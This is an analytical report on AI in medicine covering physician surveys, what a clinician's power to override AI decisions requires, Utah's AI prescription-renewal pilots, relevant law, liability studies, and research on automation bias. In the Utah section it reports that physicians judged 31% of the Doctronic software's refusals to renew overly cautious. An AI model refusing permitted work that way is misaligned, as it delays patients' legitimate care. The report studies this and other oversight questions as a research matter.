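| | West Health-Gallup | AMA |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | More than 1,000 in primary care | 1,692 physicians, a quarter of them in primary care |
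| Timing | Published November 2026 | January 15 to February 2, 2026 |
| AI use at work | 89% in the past year | 72% currently |
| Use closest to diagnosis | 53% for reviewing test results, scans or imaging | 17% for assistive diagnosis |
| Training | 20% formal | 73% from any source |

Some of the difference in use must come from the questions. A doctor who asked a chatbot about one drug in March counts as a user in Gallup's survey, but might not tell the AMA that AI was part of the practice. The same applies to test results, since pasting a puzzling lab value into a chatbot is very different from installing diagnostic software. Use also grew during 2026, and primary care doctors may have more reason than surgeons to look things up. Wolters Kluwer's finding that only 9% of doctors had never used AI at work is close to Gallup's result.

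The two training figures are probably compatible. The AMA counted any training from eight kinds of source, including employers, professional societies and AI companies, and many of those sessions may have been too brief or informal for Gallup's respondents to call formal training. Only 11% of the AMA's trained physicians, or about 8% of all physicians, said they had received "a lot" from any source, so thorough training is rare in both surveys. Having at least some training was more common among physicians in hospitals (79%) than among those in solo practice (55%).

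Ninety-two percent of physicians told the AMA they were interested in further training in AI. About half would like it as part of learning the electronic health record, the software they already use for patients' charts, and 46% would like it on the job. Only 14% wanted it from AI companies. This training matters to Gallup's finding because patients were comfortable with AI only if a provider could override it, and most of those providers have had no formal preparation for judging its output.

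The AMA also reports that 88% of physicians are at least mildly concerned that doctors who rely on AI may lose skills. 70% were somewhat or very concerned about medical students and residents, but only 28% about themselves. Among physicians in their first ten years of practice, 35% were worried about their own skills, compared with 21% of those with over 30 years of practice. In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 74% of clinicians expected loss of skill to be one of the greatest risks of relying too much on AI.

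### Whether misjudging patients delays useful tools

Yesil argues that health systems risk delaying beneficial tools because they misread how skeptical patients are. For this to happen, clinicians must expect patients to object to a tool and hold it back for that reason, and the tool must be one that would improve care. Clinicians have some power to hold tools back, or at least want it. In the AMA's survey, 55% wanted a practice to consult them about adopting AI, and another 30% wanted responsibility for putting it in place.

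The argument is weakest on whether clinicians' beliefs about patients affect which AI tools they adopt. If 89% of Gallup's clinicians use AI and only 36% think their patients are comfortable with AI decisions, at least 53% use AI without thinking so. Lacking that belief hasn't kept them from using it. But most of that use is looking things up and writing, which patients may never notice. Clinicians might be much more reluctant to install a tool that proposes treatments if patients seemed likely to complain. Yesil's own post also names poor training and badly designed workflows as the real barriers, and clinicians would still face both if they understood patients better.

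The main reply is that clinicians have their own reasons for caution. When the AMA asked physicians what would help them adopt an AI tool, 88% rated it important that a trusted body had validated the tool's safety and effectiveness and kept monitoring it, and 86% rated assurances about data privacy important. Coverage under ordinary malpractice insurance was also among the top requirements. When tools came from outside their institution, 71% of physicians were concerned about patient privacy, compared with 42% for tools their institution provided. AMA chief executive John Whyte says in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* that doctors will trust these tools only if they are safe and effective.

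The AMA also had physicians rank seven possible regulations by how much each would increase their trust in AI and likelihood of adopting it. Clear rules on who is legally responsible when something goes wrong came first, with an average rank of 3.0, and 31% of physicians made them their top choice. Requirements to get patients' consent and to tell patients about AI came last, at 4.7 and 4.8. The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in publicizing their wish for legal protection, but the ranking is believable because the doctor is an obvious person to sue.

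This evidence favors the reply, though it doesn't rule out Yesil's argument. Physicians ranked only the seven regulations, so they could not say that patients' acceptance mattered more to them. To test the argument directly, researchers could tell a random half of a group of clinicians about the 56% and then ask everyone whether they would adopt a particular tool. If the informed half were no more willing, a better knowledge of what patients accept would be unlikely to speed up adoption.

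Misjudging patients might do more damage to what doctors tell them. A doctor who expects a patient to object has a reason to use the software without mentioning it. Physicians ranked disclosure rules last, though Pasquini and Kikuchi found that most adults want to be told. If doctors keep quiet, they also lose the chance to learn that many patients wouldn't have minded.

The 56% figure would help a hospital choose software more than it would help a doctor treat one patient, because the doctor would have to ask whether that patient is among the other 44%.

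## What a power to review and override amounts to

A hospital that chose AI software because of Gallup's result would still have to decide what happens when a doctor doesn't respond to one of the software's decisions. Several quite different arrangements would meet the condition in Vaidya's account that a clinician "can" review and override the AI.

### One prescription under four arrangements

Suppose a 68-year-old woman takes amlodipine for high blood pressure, and her readings at home stay around 150/92. Software analyzes the readings and recommends switching to lisinopril, another common drug, which would usually be reasonable. But last week a blood test at another hospital found high potassium. Lisinopril can raise potassium further, and very high levels can disturb the heart's rhythm. Her doctor has seen the test result, but it wasn't in the data the software used.

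If the AI only advises, it shows the doctor lisinopril as an option. The doctor remembers the potassium, chooses something else and writes the prescription.

Under prior approval, the software fills in the order for lisinopril and puts it in the doctor's queue. The pharmacy gets nothing until the doctor accepts the order. If the doctor is away for a week, the woman has another week of high blood pressure, but she doesn't get the wrong drug.

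The AI can also decide first and leave the provider to override it afterwards. A prescription, for example, goes straight to the pharmacy, and the doctor gets a message. A doctor who reads the message that afternoon can probably cancel the prescription before the patient collects the pills. If the doctor is away, the patient starts taking them before the doctor has reviewed the prescription.

With autonomous AI, the order goes to the pharmacy without any provider looking at the patient's case. Her doctor might stop the drug at the next appointment, but doctors can do that with any drug.

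| Arrangement | If the provider does nothing | Does "can review and override" describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises, provider decides | No change of drug | Loosely, since there is only advice to ignore |
| Prior approval | No change of drug | Yes |
| AI decides, provider may override afterwards | She takes lisinopril | Yes |
| Autonomous AI | She takes lisinopril | No |

Gallup's condition therefore covers two arrangements. If the doctor does nothing, the AI's decision is blocked under prior approval but stands under an override afterwards. The literal wording is closer to an override afterwards, but many respondents may have pictured prior approval, which resembles how doctors already sign off on trainees' work. A clinic could even stretch the phrase to cover autonomous AI by keeping a log of decisions that a doctor is entitled to open but never does.

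### What a real override needs

The power to override does little to protect this woman unless her doctor learns of the switch before she has taken enough lisinopril to do harm. So for the power to be real, the doctor must hear of the decision in time to act on it. A weekly summary of everything the software did would inform the doctor, but possibly too late.

The doctor also needs to see the grounds for the decision. If the message gives only the drug and the dose, the doctor cannot tell that the software lacked the potassium result. A list of the tests it used would show the gap, but the doctor must be competent to notice it. A doctor who treats blood pressure every day probably would notice, but a dermatologist covering the queue for a colleague might not.

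The last requirement is authority to reverse the decision without a penalty. A clinic can formally grant this authority and still discourage doctors from using it, for example by asking for a written reason when they override the software but not when they accept its decision, or by ranking them on how often they disagree with it.

Too many decisions can make the power to review and override ineffective. A doctor with 200 AI decisions to review in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, with no time for seeing patients. If the doctor disagrees with 20 of them and spends ten minutes sorting out each one, the other 180 get about a minute and a half apiece. Apart from any errors a hurried reviewer misses, a doctor can't override a decision without reading it. If decisions need approval before they take effect, an overloaded doctor either falls behind or starts approving them unread. Falling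 behind is worse when decisions take effect before review. If the doctor gets through only 60 of the 200, the AI has acted autonomously for the other 140 patients, although the clinic's policy hasn't changed.

The clinic could have the software pick out the 30 riskiest decisions for review. That would help with known risks, such as a high dose or a frail patient. It would not help the woman in the example, because the software has no information about her potassium and would class her switch as routine.

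A power to override protects patients less when the decision can't be undone. Surgery is the obvious example, but an ordinary prescription can also do irreversible harm. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, points out in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. A doctor can stop the drug after a serious bleed but can't reverse the bleed. For decisions like these, patients have real protection only if the provider reviews the decision before it takes effect. A later override works better where harm builds slowly. If a doctor reviews a 90-day renewal within a week, the patient won't yet have taken most of the pills.

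### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

Autonomous AI has been allowed in American medicine since April 2018, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months. No eye doctor reads the photographs first. The FDA has since authorized competing systems, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS.

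In the trial behind the 2018 authorization, which enrolled 900 people at primary care sites, the software correctly identified about 87% of people with more than mild disease and 91% of those without it. If 200 of 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, those rates would produce 246 referrals, 72 of them unnecessary. A specialist examines everyone who follows up on a referral and can reject the software's finding, so these patients get something like an override. The other 754 would go home, including 26 who have the disease. Nobody reviews their results, though next year's screening may catch some of the misses. The system can still be worthwhile, because many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye exam and would probably not be screened otherwise.

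### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has an arrangement designed to move along the scale. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows software from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent tests. The software checks a prescription database, then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a drug or change a treatment plan. It could renew the woman's amlodipine but couldn't switch her to lisinopril, although both drugs are on its list.

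Other companies have since joined. Legion Health also handles refills, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla Health is allowed to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) calls this the first state-regulated path for AI to issue initial prescriptions.

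| Stage of review | Doctronic (refills) | Legion Health (refills) | Nolla Health (acne) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pharmacy gets the order | A physician checks every renewal for the first 250 patients | A physician checks the first 250 requests and must agree with over 98% | Two physicians check every prescription, with at least 95% agreement needed to move on |
| After the order has gone out | Physicians check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | Physicians check the next 1,000 requests and must agree with over 99% | Weekly physician review |
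| Long term | Monthly check of 5–10% of renewals | Monthly random sample | Monthly check of at least 10% |

In the opening stage, physicians approve renewals beforehand, and in the middle stage they can override them afterwards. In the long-term stage, most patients get autonomous AI, since at least 90% of Doctronic's renewals would go through without a physician's review. Sampling can reveal a mistake that the software keeps making, which the company can then fix, but it does very little for the individual patient. If 1% of 5,000 monthly renewals were wrong and physicians checked a random 10%, they would see about 5 of the 50 errors, possibly weeks after the patients had started taking the pills.

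Doctronic's software was not yet operating autonomously, although *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in JAMA Health Forum, describes it that way. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found the pilot still in its opening phase after seven months. The state has also made that phase harder to leave. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own and the office's approval to advance. The pilot's original term ended in October 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether the office extended it. The wider program was still growing that month. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

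The early results come from Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. Fierce Healthcare reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. That would fall short of the 98% Utah requires of Legion. Agreement rises to 97% if approval by either the first physician or a second one counts. When the first physician objected, then, the second approved the recommendation about two times in three. Some of those objections may have been excessive, but counting either physician's approval is a much easier test than Nolla's, which requires two physicians to approve each prescription.

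The software declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those refusals overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can tune the system to approve more. That would spare patients some delays, but it would also mean that doctors see fewer cases once routine review ends.

About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. It rated the risk from disagreements between the software and doctors as minor-to-moderate or lower. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit. These results are encouraging, but a licensed practitioner had to authorize every request during that period, so the results can't show how safe the software would be without one.

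The same objection applies to the state's answer to its critics. In a letter dated April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made and called for the program's suspension. In reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed to the licensed physician who reviews every refill in phase one. The board also had reason to worry about the later phases, when the physician would no longer review every refill beforehand.

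The pilots do keep other people in the process. Pharmacists can see that a Doctronic renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of the company's physicians, and patients can ask for a human review at any point. A pharmacist who knew about the woman's potassium could stop a bad order, but pharmacists often don't have a patient's test results, and the reviewing physician may not have them either. A physician who sees only what the software collected can check its reasoning but will struggle to notice what it missed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the Doctronic pilot should require access to the health record held by the patient's regular provider.

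Every refill also carries a licensed physician's name, so a patient might reasonably assume the physician approved it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains that the approval can be direct or through a protocol physicians set for the software. The Doctronic agreement also protects the named prescriber from certain state disciplinary action for relying on the AI, provided that the prescriber has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. That clause is hard to reconcile with the office's statement that licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched".

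But the software should be compared with how refills normally work. Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If that is right, a patient who answers the software's questions about side effects may get a more careful check than a busy office provides, even with no doctor involved.

### Proposals to let AI prescribe

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July 2026 that, outside such exemptions, state and federal laws still limit prescribing to licensed professionals. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving some rules for AI, and lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favors AI. Its health policy director attributes the resistance mainly to the economic fears of doctors and other health workers. Doctors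 do have an economic interest, but that doesn't answer Smith's point that a patient's condition can change between renewals.

ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) describes a federal bill that would go further, letting AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorized it and the FDA approved it. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House sent it to committee. The article mentions no requirement that a provider be able to override a prescription, so Gallup's majority is not evidence of public support for the bill.

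### What the law requires

Federal law does not generally require that doctors be able to override medical AI. The closest rule helps determine which software the FDA regulates as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that gives recommendations to a health professional can be exempt if the professional can independently review the basis for them, so that the professional isn't meant to rely mainly on the software when making a decision about an individual patient. Software that analyzes medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption, which is why the eye-screening systems needed the FDA's authorization.

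A program that suggested lisinopril to the woman's doctor, listed the readings and tests it had used and cited the treatment guideline would probably be exempt. One that sent the order straight to the pharmacy would not be, because it would be acting rather than recommending. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026 but still considers urgent decisions a poor fit, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation independently.

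The test therefore covers two of the things a doctor needs for a real override, access to the reasons for a recommendation and time to consider them. But it applies to what the software is designed to allow, and a doctor who receives 200 recommendations a day may have no time to use the explanations. The program would still be exempt in that doctor's clinic, and neither the FDA nor, in practice, the doctor would check its recommendations.

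Doctronic's position under federal law is unsettled. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Doctronic's executives consider the software part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA said it had not authorized any AI chatbots. Utah's agreements waive only state rules, so they don't settle the federal question.

California has a stricter rule for insurers. Since January 2025, its Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. Refusals therefore need a professional's prior approval, but insurers can still let software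 approve care automatically. The difference makes sense for patients, because a wrong refusal can leave them without treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to design them so that the people overseeing them can "disregard, override or reverse" the output. Those people must also be able to understand the system's limits, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Another article requires hospitals and other organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules cover most of what a real override needs, but they set no minimum time for reviewing a case and don't require a person to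 approve each decision. They also don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. The original start date was August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028.

### Who is liable

American courts ordinarily judge a doctor who follows a wrong AI recommendation as they would any other doctor, by what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the circumstances. If the woman's doctor approved lisinopril with the potassium result in the chart, the software's recommendation would be a weak defense. She might also sue the clinic or the software's maker, but courts have decided few cases on medical AI so far, so it is hard to predict how they would divide the blame.

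The same standard applies in the reverse case, but the evidence against the doctor is stronger. Suppose the software had seen the potassium result and warned against lisinopril, and the doctor prescribed it anyway. Overriding a correct warning isn't automatically negligent, since the doctor may have had a good reason, but the patient's lawyer can show the jury the warning. Doctors will sometimes be wrong in such disagreements. In a study by Doctronic's own scientists, cited in the company's proposal to Utah, expert reviewers compared the software with clinicians in cases where their diagnoses differed, and rated the software's performance superior in 36.1% of them.

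When no provider reviews the case, there may be no doctor whose judgment a court can examine. To address this, Utah requires a named physician on each order and requires companies to self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that covers AI. Patients in the pilots keep their right to sue.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested how jurors might judge a radiologist who overrode an AI in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (NEJM AI, 2025). About 1,300 American adults read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the problem, then asked participants whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

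| Share siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it, radiologist did not | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Compared with using no AI, the share of participants siding with the patient was 17 points higher for the bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer when the radiologist had rejected a correct AI finding. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the share was only 6 points lower for the bleed and 1 point lower for the cancer, differences small enough to be chance. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong generally made them more lenient toward the radiologist, which suggests that a defense lawyer would want to introduce the software's false alarms as evidence.

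Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, so the percentages may not carry over to a courtroom. The study also covered only missed disease, not cases where a radiologist follows a false alarm and sends a healthy patient for a risky biopsy. In an earlier experiment on treatment decisions, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 adults to judge a doctor's choice of drug dose. Accepting the AI's advice reduced the doctor's risk of liability when the advice was for standard care, but rejecting advice to depart from standard care gave no similar protection.

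These results give a doctor a reason to go along with the software, particularly when it warns of disease. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and 10 of the patients have cancer. A radiologist who orders follow-up tests for all 100 will test 90 people who don't have it, and probably none of them will sue. If the radiologist instead overrides 80 of the flags and is right about 79, those 79 patients avoid unnecessary tests, but the eightieth may sue and use the AI's warning as evidence.

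## Whether doctors catch the AI's mistakes

Doctors who review an AI's decisions correct some of its errors, but they also introduce new ones by overruling it when it was right. People who told Gallup they were comfortable with AI decisions under a provider's control presumably assumed that the review would remove more errors than it added. It often does, but that depends on both the software and the doctor.

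### When a review reduces errors

Let e be the AI's error rate, c the chance that the doctor corrects an error, and f the chance that the doctor replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A share e(1 − c) of all decisions will be AI errors that the doctor lets through, and a share (1 − e)f will be right answers that the doctor spoils. The error rate after review is the sum of the two:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

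Without a review, the error rate would be e. The review therefore lowers the error rate only if ec, the share of decisions the doctor corrects, exceeds (1 − e)f, the share the doctor changes from right to wrong.

Suppose a doctor corrects half of the AI's errors (c = 0.5) and changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones (f = 0.02). The table shows what happens to 1,000 decisions by an AI that is wrong 10% of the time and 1,000 by one that is wrong 2% of the time.

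| Per 1,000 decisions | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors before review | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the doctor corrects | 50 | 10 |
| Right answers the doctor spoils | 18 | 19.6 |
| Errors after review | 68 | 29.6 |

The review cuts the error rate from 10% to 6.8% for the less accurate AI, but raises it from 2% to 2.96% for the more accurate one. The doctor is equally careful with both, but the more accurate AI makes fewer errors to correct and gives slightly more correct answers that the doctor might wrongly change. With these values of c and f, the review adds more errors than it removes once the AI's error rate is below about 3.8%.

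This calculation assumes that the doctor reads every decision, that each answer is clearly right or wrong, and that c and f are the same for both systems. The last assumption is doubtful. A more accurate AI probably makes subtler mistakes, and a doctor who rarely sees one may stop looking, so c could be lower. But a doctor who knows the AI is nearly always right should overrule it less often. If f fell to 0.005, the review would cut the better system's error rate from 2% to about 1.5%.

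The formula also counts a fatal overdose and a slightly less effective skin cream as one error each. A review that adds ten trivial errors and prevents one death is worth having, but the formula would score it as a net loss. The formula puts no value on accountability either, though a patient who has been harmed may want a person who can explain the decision and answer for it.

Rare failures are another reason to keep a doctor involved. Suppose a faulty update makes the better AI wrong half the time for a day. Review by the same doctor would cut that day's error rate from 50% to 26%. On an ordinary day the review adds 0.96 points to the error rate, so it would leave the total number of errors unchanged if about one day in 26 were that bad. Such failures should be much rarer than that, but they could be much more dangerous than the doctor's everyday mistakes.

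### Following wrong advice

Automation bias makes c smaller, since a doctor who leans toward the software's answer will miss more of its errors. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had chosen. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

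| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures give rough values for the formula. The right-hand column is c, and f is 100% minus the middle column. If 30% of the suggestions are wrong, as in the set of 40, inexperienced radiologists would have an error rate of 38%, worse than if they accepted every suggestion. Very experienced ones would have an error rate of 29%, barely an improvement. The calculation probably understates the radiologists' accuracy, because BI-RADS has several categories and a near miss counted as an error.

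In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that software in clinical use is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the experiment's ratings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that radiologists at every level are susceptible to bad advice, but poor evidence of how often this happens in a clinic.

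Experience gave better protection in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers checked 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan clear in 63% of readings without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without the AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

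AI can also mislead doctors by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI had missed, the readers found a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. This matters for Gallup's condition because doctors think of overriding the AI when they see a recommendation they disagree with, and an unmarked scan doesn't prompt them to do so.

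The same problem appears outside radiology. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. The Hospitalist reports that 457 clinicians each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that an ordinary AI model that explained its predictions raised accuracy by 4.4 points over the clinicians' baseline, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3.

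Those experiments used image-reading or prediction software. Many doctors now consult large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which give advice in fluent prose. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested how bad advice from such a model affects doctors. They gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. Each physician could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

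Physicians offered unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered advice with planted errors. The first group named the correct diagnosis as their top choice in 90.5% of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1%. The second group's average includes three cases with sound advice. If they did as well as the first group on those cases, they got only about 62% of the flawed cases right, or 54% using the researchers' adjusted difference. So c was probably somewhat above one half, close to the value in the worked example. It must have been lower among physicians who read the bad advice, since those who never consulted ChatGPT could not be misled by it.

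All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, but they were still susceptible to its mistakes. The trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse, because it included none. That matters here because most of the clinicians Gallup surveyed had no formal training in AI.

Doctors may be no more likely to accept bad advice from software than from colleagues. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, believing it came from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. A hospital that replaced its AI with a second doctor could have the same problem, though a second doctor would not repeat the same mistake across thousands of patients.

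### Rejecting right advice

Doctors also make the opposite mistake of giving the AI's predictions too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz first reported this in 2023 from an experiment with radiologists reading chest X-rays. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) puts the number of radiologists at 227 and calls the result automation neglect. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia and an equally reliable AI puts it at 80%. If the two judgments rest on different evidence, the radiologist should move to roughly 50%. One who moves only to 30% has ignored most of the AI's information. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists learned to weigh AI predictions properly, hospitals would usually do better to give each X-ray to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by the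 AI.

Neglect may also explain the results of *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial of GPT-4. Fifty physicians worked through up to six complex written cases, half with GPT-4 and half with only ordinary reference sources. Graders who did not know which group they were marking gave a median score of 76% to the physicians with GPT-4 and 74% to those without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, yet having access to it barely helped the physicians.

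The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that clashed with their first impressions, but Goh and colleagues did not test this. Some may have asked GPT-4 poor questions and so never seen the right answer. The cases were also tidy written summaries, so GPT-4 did not have to examine a patient or decide which facts to include, as somebody must in a clinic.

A follow-up suggests that poor use of the software explains much of the result. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases and scoring with 70 American physicians. This time the researchers set up GPT-4 to give its own analysis, compare it with the physician's, list where the two disagreed and comment on each diagnosis. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored 85%, and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%. The baseline without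 AI was 75%, almost the same as in the earlier trial. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%.

The physicians still didn't outperform the AI, though the difference was small enough to be chance. In the group that answered first, some physicians abandoned good answers after seeing the AI's analysis, but improvements were more common. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

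Other trials since Goh's have also been more favorable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a modest gain from GPT-4 in a later trial of patient care tasks and suggests that the benefits may be larger when physicians are trained in AI or follow a structured procedure.

In all these trials the physician decided and the AI advised. If the AI's decision instead stands unless the doctor steps in, rejecting correct advice does more damage, because the patient would have received the right answer if the doctor had done nothing. Rejecting correct advice is also likely to become the more important of the two failures as the software improves. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes for doctors to catch.

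### Overrides in working hospitals

In experiments, researchers can plant errors and count how many of them doctors catch. Hospital data come from real patients, but it is often unclear whether the doctor or the AI was right. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. A large American health system had introduced software that flags suspected clots, moves those scans to the top of the queue and shows the radiologist where to look. The 389 radiologists could still disagree with the software.

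The doctors agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it properly. The researchers couldn't tell which from these figures without knowing how many of the rejected flags were real clots.

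Follow-up scans give some indication of who was right, but only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, both found no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have cleared the clot. Death rates stayed roughly the same after the hospitals introduced the software, which is reassuring, but they would not reveal most missed or mistaken diagnoses.

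The chance of an override depended heavily on which radiologist read the scan. Even after years of use, some rejected half of the AI's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them. The researchers also tracked how often radiologists hovered over the AI's alerts with the mouse. Those who hovered over about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91% of the clots the AI flagged. Agreement was 81% both for radiologists who hovered over very few alerts, who may have been ignoring the software, and for those who hovered over nearly half, who may have been checking it closely. A hospital therefore couldn't tell from a high override rate alone whether its radiologists were reviewing the AI's findings carefully or hardly at all.

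Automation bias may be less of a concern in some settings than in others. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment with notes by doctors who had not. A statistical model could hardly distinguish the two sets, which suggests that doctors weren't copying the chatbot. But this doesn't show that they were catching its errors, because they would have written the same notes if they had ignored it.

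Some failures are hard for any individual doctor to notice. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez cites a later check on 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor can dismiss a false alert at the bedside, but can't easily tell from seeing one patient at a time how many cases the software has missed. The hospital has to measure that. Otherwise it doesn't know e, let alone whether its doctors' reviews help.

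### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that doctors and AI can do better together comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's national screening program to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, and Sánchez gives the main figures from the trial's reports.

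| Result | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the readers correctly cleared, was the same in both groups. The AI therefore helped radiologists find more cancers without more false alarms, and it cut their reading workload by 44%.

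The AI in this trial gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, not a diagnosis that a doctor could later override. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software also gave the radiologists decision support while they read. A radiologist therefore looked at every mammogram before anyone told the woman a result.

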